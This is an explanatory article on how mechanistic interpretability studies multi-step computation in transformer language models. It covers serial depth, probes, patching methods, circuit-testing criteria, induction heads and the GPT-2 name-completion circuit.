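# How large language models compute on their internal features: what mechanistic studies have shown about multi-step processing

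## How a language model is built, and what counts as a computation inside it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To produce a longer answer, the software picks one token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers choose the network's architecture, then train the network by adjusting its numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large body of text. They do not write the steps the trained model uses to get from a question to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability aims to recover those steps from the weights and from the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

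Given the prompt "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", a capable model continues with "euro", although the prompt never mentions France. Whether the model derives "France" as an intermediate step, and how anyone could tell, depends on what its parts can do.

### From tokens to scores

Almost all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described in the terms most researchers now use. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be a few hundred entries long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running record that the model keeps at each token position. A stack of layers then works on the stream. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part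 (for multi-layer perceptron), and each part reads the stream and adds its result to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

or, for the stream *h* at one position after layer *l*, *hₗ* = *hₗ₋₁* + *aₗ* + *mₗ*. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the rule in this compact form. It leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which matters little for the argument. The MLP part runs after the attention part, so its input already includes what attention has just added.

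Information moves between token positions only through attention. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value vector from the stream at that position and each earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines how much weight that position gets. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the total by one more matrix and writes the result into the current position's stream. At the word "is", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "Tower" and copy part of what the stream there contains. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads and what it copies are separate choices, set by different pairs of matrices.

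An MLP layer processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the values of its hidden units, or neurons, which typically number four times the stream's dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each value, such as ReLU, which was common in early models and sets negative values to zero. A second matrix maps the result back to the size of the stream. The nonlinearity allows a neuron to respond to a combination of properties, which a weighted sum alone could not do.

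After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Because the update rule applies at every layer, the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the attention and MLP layers added. What one layer writes stays there unless a later one cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this kind of cancelling. Researchers can therefore split the logit of "euro" into contributions from individual components, although normalisation complicates the split. But each layer computes its term from the stream it receives, so later terms depend on earlier ones.

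### Why the number of layers limits the number of steps

Layer 21 and the layers above it can read what layer 20 writes, but layer 19 cannot. Attention to earlier positions does not get around this, because a head in layer 20 reads the stream at those positions as layer 19 left it. So if one step of reasoning needs the result of another, the components that carry it out must sit higher in the stack than those that produce the result. Suppose that France first appeared in the stream at layer 30, while every component that could turn a country into its currency sat below layer 25. The model could not use those components to get from France to its currency before producing its next token.

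GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an attention stage and an MLP stage, so it runs 192 stages in sequence. This is a loose upper limit on the number of dependent steps, since "layer" is an informal unit and a single step may take several layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. They measure the longest possible chain of operations between one readable token and the next, where each operation needs the previous one's output. Summing *n* numbers adds only about log₂ *n* operations to the chain, because pairs can be added at the same time. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. Most of these operations are additions inside matrix multiplications, so the bounds are not counts of reasoning steps.

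The measure is useful for showing what makes a model deep. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, work with a close variant, for which the depth of a standard transformer is roughly

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

with *L* layers, a stream of *d* dimensions and a text of *S* tokens. With 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82. Doubling the width of the stream raises that to 86. Doubling the number of layers doubles the whole figure. A wider model can do far more at once but hardly more in sequence.

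A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written "France", that token enters the first layer on the next run, and every later layer can build on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in a standard transformer, this written text, called the chain of thought, is the only way for a late layer's output to get back to an early layer. Each written token allows another pass through all the layers, but the result has to be reduced to a single item of the vocabulary.

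Complexity theorists have proved versions of this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a small class solvable by circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the input. With *T* written steps, it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of *T* gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that adding a number of steps logarithmic in the input length helps little, while a number proportional to the input length is enough to recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check. These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do as inputs grow without limit. They don't rule out a model answering a two-step question without written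 steps, since two steps fit easily into the depth of any modern model.

Training may still not teach a model to use all of its available capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models had to give a year that depended on an unnamed intermediate person, without writing down who that person was. Most models performed close to random guessing, and the ability began to emerge only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Larger models may well do better. According to the paper, if each written step covers two hops of reasoning instead of one, the same length of text can in principle carry reasoning twice as deep.

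Some newer designs, such as the looped transformer, send the stream through the same block several times before producing a token. The model therefore runs more layers than it contains, and its depth grows with the number of loops. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports that OpenAI used this method in part of Astra. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

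### Features, superposition and intermediate results

The stream at "Tower" is a list of thousands of numbers, and no single number has to mean anything on its own. Researchers usually describe the stream's content in terms of features, which are properties of the input, or results derived from it, that the model represents. They commonly work on the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the numbers the network produces as it runs. If there is a France direction, projecting the stream onto it measures how strongly the stream represents France, and adding more of that direction should push the model's behaviour towards France. The whole stream is then approximately a weighted sum of such directions.

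Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property that people can interpret and that the activations encode. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require it to be causally relevant to what the model does. Reporting a "France feature" is therefore already a causal claim under the stricter definition, while the looser one leaves causal relevance to be tested.

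A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, with slight overlaps between features. A strong France signal would then also produce a weak signal on a number of unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLP layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons write into the stream, which is a reason to expect such crowding.

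Both ideas remain hypotheses. Barez and colleagues list representations that a single direction describes badly. They also warn that neurons responding to several unrelated things, the usual sign of superposition, can arise even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. Superposition may also be less of an obstacle in the MLP layers than researchers once assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into more readable parts.

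An intermediate result is a feature that some layers compute from the input and later layers use to reach the output. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the candidate is France, the bridge entity between the tower and the euro. If no later layer uses the France feature, it is a by-product and doesn't count as an intermediate result.

### Three ways to arrive at the euro

In the textbook account, early layers combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" into one landmark and write its country, France, into the residual stream. Later layers combine France with the request for a currency and write something that raises the logit of "euro". This only works if the model finds the country in an earlier layer than the currency. The advantage is that the model can reuse its knowledge of French money for any other French landmark.

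A model using a memorised association could answer without first identifying France. Text about visiting the tower often gives prices in euros, and the weights could link the two much as they link "Barack" to "Obama". Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found signs of both kinds of processing in a small Llama 3 model. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym became readable in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it could answer correctly without the director ever becoming readable. They call processing "direct" when the intermediate result does not become readable, so direct processing need not be rote memory. It was most common in tasks where one fixed shift moves the vector for the question's subject close to the vector for the answer.

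The model could also add up separate cues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "currency" adds 3 to the logits of "dollar", "yen" and "euro", and that "Eiffel Tower" adds 3 to those of "Paris", "France" and "euro". Then "euro" has the highest total, 6, without any component having looked up a country's currency. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found this additive pattern in one-step questions, such as which country the Colosseum is in, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Some heads extracted facts about the subject whatever the question was, while others raised the logits of many countries without depending on the subject. One head extracted currencies and cities along with countries, so "Eiffel Tower" could plausibly raise "euro" along with "France". This is an inference, since each prompt in the paper required only a single fact.

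A model can use all three routes on the same prompt, each adding to the same logit. The example is also easier than it looks, because about twenty countries use the euro and an intermediate result as vague as "western Europe" would be enough. For a question about Mount Fuji and the yen, the intermediate result would have to be Japan specifically.

### Decodable, causally used, computed by a known mechanism

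Every route ends in "euro", so the evidence must come from inside the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such evidence by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, on which a correlation alone never establishes what an intervention would do. The strength of a claim about France therefore depends on the kind of evidence behind it.

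The weakest claim is that France is decodable, meaning that a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) or a similar readout can identify the country as France from the stream. This claim is compatible with all three routes. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", Chughtai and colleagues saw a head extract "basketball", even though the prompt asked for a country. A model might similarly write France at "Tower" regardless of the question, and get the euro from somewhere else.

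In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that probes can recover information a model does not need for its task. They trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for its counterpart trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors.

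If France is causally used, replacing it with Japan in the stream, without changing the prompt, should change the answer to "yen". This is a stronger claim than decodability, because a France feature can be decodable even if no later layer depends on it, and then the answer would stay "euro". The direction of the change also matters, since an edit that only makes the model less sure of "euro" may have done general damage. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) takes the related approach of removing a property and measuring how this affects performance on the main task. A successful swap also shows that the activations distinguish France from Japan, so causal use implies that the country is decodable in principle, even if a simple probe misses it.

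A successful swap doesn't show where the model got France from or how it turned France into the euro. According to Joshi and colleagues, such an experiment shows only that intervening at this place changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. To claim that a known mechanism computed the result, researchers must identify the heads and neurons that derive France from "Eiffel Tower", the later ones that use it, and how their weights turn a country and a request for its currency into a score for "euro". This account, usually a circuit, can fail in more ways than the claim a swap supports. It has to predict which components will break the answer when disabled and which will not, and it has to hold for landmarks the researchers did not study. Even if a circuit passes these tests, other circuits may fit the same results. Barez and colleagues also caution that an analysis can find one real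 causal path and miss others that contribute to the same answer.

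## Probes, patching and circuits: how internal steps are tested

Researchers can record a model's activations and try to decode information from them, or they can change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Decoding can show at most that the activations contain information about France while the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt. Showing that the model uses this information to produce its answer, or establishing how it does so, requires changing the activations.

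### Probes and control tasks

To build a probe for a landmark's country, a researcher runs the model on many prompts about landmarks and saves the residual stream at the landmark's last token, in one layer. Each saved vector *h* gets a country as its label. A linear probe then computes

probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Researchers train the probe by adjusting *W* and *b* while keeping the model's weights fixed, then measure its accuracy on vectors it was not trained on. They usually repeat this for every layer to see where a property becomes readable.

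A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents. If the vector identifies only the landmark, a probe can still name the country by memorising which country each landmark is in. To measure how easily a probe memorises, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

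They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older architecture. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

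*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language and may leave a trivial task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control tasks dropped substantially when the model's weights were random, so the score depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. Selectivity is therefore more useful as a warning about powerful probes than as a measure of what a model encodes. For landmarks, a simpler safeguard is to test the probe on landmarks that were not in its training data.

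Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the country can be decoded from the model's activations. A later section covers cases where a model does not use the information a probe finds.

### Reading a layer through the model's own output

The logit lens needs no training, because it applies the model's own unembedding matrix to an earlier layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the update rule for the residual stream. If *U* is the unembedding matrix, the model's output can be written in terms of the stream at any layer *l*:

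final logits = LayerNorm(*hₗ* + the updates from all later layers) · *U*

The lens sets those later updates to zero:

lens logits at layer *l* = LayerNorm(*hₗ*) · *U*

The output is a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer *l*. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, a high score for "France" in the middle layers and for "euro" in later ones would fit a two-step process.

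The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but not on every model. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others, with a bias of about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

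The tuned lens removes much of this bias by first multiplying *hₗ* by a matrix and adding a vector. Each layer has its own matrix and vector, trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction. This training makes the lens awkward for studying intermediate results, since it may output "euro" for a state that represents France. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. The J-lens, covered in a later section, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

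*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to translate its own activations into text. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves one vector, such as the residual stream at "Tower" in layer 15. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which sets up a pattern of repetition. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the vector at "?" with the saved one, transformed if necessary, and interprets the text the model generates as a description of what the saved vector encodes. Inserting the vector unchanged at the last layer reduces the method to the logit lens.

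Other second prompts can elicit a description or a particular attribute. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", descriptions from successive layers changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. Patchscopes used no training data and extracted attributes significantly better than probes in six of twelve tasks.

But the layers after the insertion keep computing. If the saved vector identified only the Eiffel Tower and the second prompt asked for a country, those layers could retrieve France. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later computation can add information the vector did not hold. The method also doesn't edit the run that produced "euro", so the reading supports only the claim that the information is decodable.

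### Removing a component

In an ablation, the researcher overwrites a component's output during a run and measures the change in the answer. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across the prompts but keeps what they share. For example, averaging a head's output over prompts about French landmarks would preserve information about France, while averaging over prompts about landmarks from around the world would remove most of it.

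Researchers can also ablate a single direction. If *w* is the direction a probe has found for a property, then

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / *w* · *w*) *w*

removes the part of the stream that lies along *w*. Amnesic probing, introduced in the previous section, uses this operation.

If the score for "euro" falls after an ablation, the model needed something that the ablation removed, but it's harder to say what. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that activations carry many facts at once, such as the language of the prompt, the landmark and the kind of fact requested, and that an ablation affects the answer if any of them matters. A fall in the score therefore doesn't establish that the model used France to reach the answer, because losing other information could also lower the score.

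### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a similar prompt that has a different answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. To patch from a Big Ben prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt, a researcher would:

1. run the model on "The currency of the country where Big Ben stands is", the clean prompt, and save its activations;
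2. run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt, the corrupted prompt, and record the output;
3. run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart from the Big Ben run.

"Clean" and "corrupted" only mark which prompt supplies the activation and which receives it. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. The usual measure of the output is a logit difference, here the logit of "pound" minus the logit of "euro". The normalised effect of a patch is

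(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that the Eiffel Tower prompt now gives the same difference as the Big Ben prompt. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Run | Logit of "pound" | Logit of "euro" | Difference | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ben prompt (clean) | 17 | 11 | +6 | 1 |
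| Eiffel Tower prompt (corrupted) | 11 | 15 | −4 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower prompt, patch A | 15 | 12 | +3 | 0.7 |
| Eiffel Tower prompt, patch B | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.4 |

Patch A has an effect of (3 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.7. Patch B has an effect of 0.4, even though it only lowered the logit for "euro" and did not raise the one for "pound". General damage to the model could do the same, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits. They still prefer logit differences to probabilities, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and their contributions to the logits roughly add up. Probabilities are less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

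Patching can also insert a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer. Restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the results can differ with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Starting from a prompt of random words, restoring the neuron's output brings back the answer, but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either output in the original prompt prevents the answer. If two components each supply the same information, restoring either is enough to bring back the answer, and corrupting only one does no harm.

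A restored activation also carries the results of all the clean run's computation in earlier layers. If patching the residual stream at layer 20 produces "pound", the relevant information was available there, but an earlier layer may have computed it.

The choice of prompts also affects which components patching can find. Both prompts in the example have a currency as the answer, so patching between them cannot find the components that represent the kind of answer needed. To find those, a researcher would need another pair, such as "The currency of" and "The language of" with the same landmark.

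### Swapping only the country

Patch A would show that the model causally uses something that differs between the two landmarks. It would not show that the model uses the country, because the stream also carries information about the landmark itself and perhaps its city. To test whether the model uses the information that the country is France, the researcher must change only that information.

Barez and colleagues describe a way to do this with a probe. The rows of the probe's matrix span a small subspace of the stream, and the researcher swaps only the part of the vector that lies in it:

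*h*′ = *h*(Eiffel Tower) + *P*[*h*(Big Ben) − *h*(Eiffel Tower)]

where *P* projects onto that subspace. If the subspace holds the country and later layers use it, the answer should change to "pound". A value taken from a prompt about Stonehenge should work just as well. If the question is about the tower's city and the model finds the city without going through the country, the same swap should leave "Paris" in place. Results like these would be good evidence that the model causally uses France.

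### Following individual paths

Changing a component's output affects everything that later uses it. Suppose disabling a head lowers the score for "euro". The head may raise that score directly, or it may pass information to a later component that raises it. Path patching separates these cases by changing what one component sends to another while the rest of the model receives the original values. In the version Wang and colleagues introduced, the altered signal travels from one head to chosen receivers without passing through other heads. The model then recomputes everything after the receivers as usual.

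Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to whole sets of paths. Take a network with two layers, *f₀* and *f₁*, each adding its result to a stream that starts as *x*. Its output is

*f₁*(*f₀*(*x*) + *x*) + *f₀*(*x*) + *x*

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. To test whether *f₁* depends on *f₀*'s output, a researcher replaces only the *x* that passes through *f₀* and then *f₁* with a different input. If the model's output stays the same, that path is unimportant for the inputs tested.

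In this framework, a hypothesis lists the important paths, and the test feeds a different input to all the others. The average change in the output is called the average unexplained effect. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this effect to the change from replacing the input on every path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test a standard account of how a small model continues repeated text. Their first set of paths explained 28.2% of the effect and a revised set 48.6%, so the standard account was missing a good deal. They also stress that such tests identify which parts matter, not what those parts compute.

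### Searching for a circuit and testing it

A model has too many paths to test by hand, so researchers often automate the search for circuits. They represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. Barez and colleagues describe an algorithm, ACDC, that starts at the output and works backwards. It patches each edge, removes it if the output changes by less than a set threshold, and otherwise keeps it and moves on to the edges that feed into it. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

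ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

effect of an edge ≈ gradient of the output measure × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes with the signal on that edge. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all edges in the graph. The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly, so it can misjudge edges whose effects are strongly nonlinear or depend on other edges. Researchers can also build the graph from features instead of components, as in the attribution graphs described in a later section.

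Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for testing a candidate circuit in their study of GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. Each sentence in the task introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after words like "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 heads by hand, using path patching. To run the circuit alone, they mean-ablated the other heads, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. *F* stands for the average logit difference between the correct name and the other name, *M* for the full model and *C* for the circuit.

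Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. The full model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Usage of the term varies, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. If a model has two identical mechanisms and either can produce the answer, a circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when researchers knock out the same components *K* from both:

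|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every *K* in *C*

Minimality rules out unnecessary components. For each component *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* such that removing *v* as well as *K* makes a clear difference:

|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| should be large for some *K*

Every component in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by little more than 1% of the model's original logit difference. Completeness was harder to establish because there were too many sets *K* to try them all. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads gave small gaps, but a search designed to find bad cases found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's full score. A simpler circuit was about as faithful, yet random knockouts alone showed that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score on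 its own is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the whole mechanism.

When a circuit passes all three tests, researchers have identified only the components that matter. Before claiming to know the mechanism, they must also work out what each component reads and writes, for example from its attention patterns and weights.

### Matching an algorithm to the network

The textbook account of the Eiffel Tower prompt is a two-step algorithm that finds the landmark's country, then finds the requested fact about that country. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) developed a general theory of when such an algorithm faithfully simplifies a network. The theory covers patching, circuit analysis and most of the other methods above. Roughly, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network's activations, and intervening on the variable must have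 the same effect as the matching intervention on the network.

To test whether part of the network holds the country, the researcher first runs the algorithm on the Eiffel Tower prompt but sets the country to its value from the Big Ben prompt, which gives "pound". The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, replacing the chosen part's activity with its activity from the Big Ben prompt, and checks whether the network also answers "pound". The match has to hold across many pairs of landmarks and several kinds of question. If the prompts begin with "The language of" instead of "The currency of", the same swap should change "French" to "English". A part that held only the currency would pass the currency test but fail the language test.

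Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a proposed explanation of the model is correct. For example, suppose the model answers a question about a landmark by first finding its country. The Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are both in France, so replacing the country activation from one with the country activation from the other should not change the answer.

The researcher also has to decide which activations stand for "country", and the complexity of this mapping needs limits. Barez and colleagues cite a result showing that a sufficiently complex mapping can match an algorithm even to a randomly initialised network. If the mapping is simple, agreement across many swaps is strong evidence that the model causally uses a country variable.

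Large models rarely match an algorithm exactly, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate causal abstraction. Researchers then report how closely the model and the algorithm agree on average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a good average can hide large errors on some inputs, which the model may handle by a different mechanism.

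## How attention heads build on the results of earlier layers

A single attention head copies information from some token positions to another. Heads can carry out a multi-step procedure together when a head in a later layer uses information that an earlier head copied. Researchers have traced a few of these procedures in detail, first in very small models and more recently in large ones, one prompt at a time.

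### Where a head reads and what it copies

Each head has four matrices, here called *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O*. The first three produce the head's queries, keys and values, and *O* maps the result back into the stream. The match between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* is their dot product:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*Qhᵢ*) · (*Khⱼ*) = *hᵢ*ᵀ(*Q*ᵀ*K*)*hⱼ*

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights *Aᵢⱼ*, and the head adds the following to the stream at *i*:

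output at *i* = the sum over *j* of *Aᵢⱼ*(*OV*)*hⱼ*

*Q* and *K* affect the result only through their product, and so do *O* and *V*. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair, which sets where the head reads, the query-key (QK) circuit, and the second, which sets what it copies, the output-value (OV) circuit. A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, a small part of the residual stream, so two heads can easily use separate parts and not affect each other.

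This division limits what one head can do. Suppose a head helps a one-layer model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", but its OV circuit copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw this kind of error in the weights of small models.

### Three ways to use an earlier head's output

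Since a later head reads a stream that already contains the earlier heads' outputs, an earlier head can affect it in three ways, illustrated here with invented steps for the Eiffel Tower prompt:

- In Q-composition, the earlier output changes the later head's query. If an earlier head has marked the position of "is" as needing a currency, a later head there could attend to positions that hold a country.
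- In K-composition, it changes a key. "Tower" could belong to any tower, but once an earlier head has copied "Eiffel" to that position, a later head can find it as a landmark.
- In V-composition, it changes a value, so the later head passes on what the earlier one delivered. "Eiffel" would travel first to "Tower" and from there to "is".

V-composition amounts to a single, longer copying operation. For example, two heads that each attend one token back can together move information two tokens forward. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, so no single copying operation can replace them.

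The weights give a first indication of which heads are connected. For K-composition, Elhage and colleagues multiply the later head's *Q*ᵀ*K* by the earlier head's *OV* and divide the size of the product by the sizes of the two factors. A result well above the value for random matrices means the later head's keys read directions the earlier head writes to. A high value doesn't show that the model uses the connection on any particular prompt.

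### The induction head

Induction heads continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Given the sequence A B C A, for example, they predict that the fifth token will be B. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back and copies information about that token to the current position.

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing |
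| 2 | B | "the token before this was A" |
| 3 | C | "the token before this was B" |
| 4 | A | "the token before this was C" |

The induction head sits in the second layer. At position 4, its query represents the current token, A, while its keys represent the entries in the last column. The query matches the key at position 2. The head's OV circuit reads the token there, B, and raises B's logit. This is called K-composition because the first head's output changes the second head's keys.

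A single attention layer can't reliably repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. For example, A B C A should continue with B, and A C B A should continue with C. In a single layer, each key comes from one token alone. Leaving position aside, B therefore gets the same score from the last A in both sequences, and so does C, so the model makes the same prediction for both. A head can also give more weight to certain distances, but the earlier A could be any distance away. A second head in the same layer wouldn't help, because it couldn't use the first one's output.

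Elhage and colleagues described this mechanism, the induction head, in 2021 in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Their composition scores pointed to K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads, though they later corrected their chart of these scores because of a software bug. A stronger test used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which ruled out help from ordinary word statistics. The second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token in the earlier copy. The model's weights provided further evidence. A circuit that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. The induction heads were at the positive extreme for both their QK and OV circuits. Elhage and colleagues call this strong evidence but not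 proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

### Four heads in a row in GPT-2 small

Induction heads are also part of a longer chain in the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022. Given prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. The circuit works roughly by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the one that is left. The table lists its main classes of heads, from the earliest step to the last.

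| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | word after the first "John" | first "John" | record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token and induction | second "John" | first "John", or the word after it | signal the repeat and where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
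| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |

The longest route passes through four heads, each in a higher layer than the one before, and uses all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, induction heads change the S-inhibition heads' values, and S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output, starting with each head's direct path to the logits. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the score for "Mary" relative to "John". These heads, called name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When they passed names directly through these heads' OV circuits, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other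 heads raised the score, so those heads normally lower it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

Patching the paths into the name movers' queries showed that four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered most, and patching all four moved attention from "Mary" to the first "John". These S-inhibition heads send both the repeated name and its earlier position, and the position has the larger effect. The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in those heads' output had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8%. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore mainly pass on a position in the text.

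If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The result fits the proposed mechanism, though such examples would not be hard to find without knowing the circuit.

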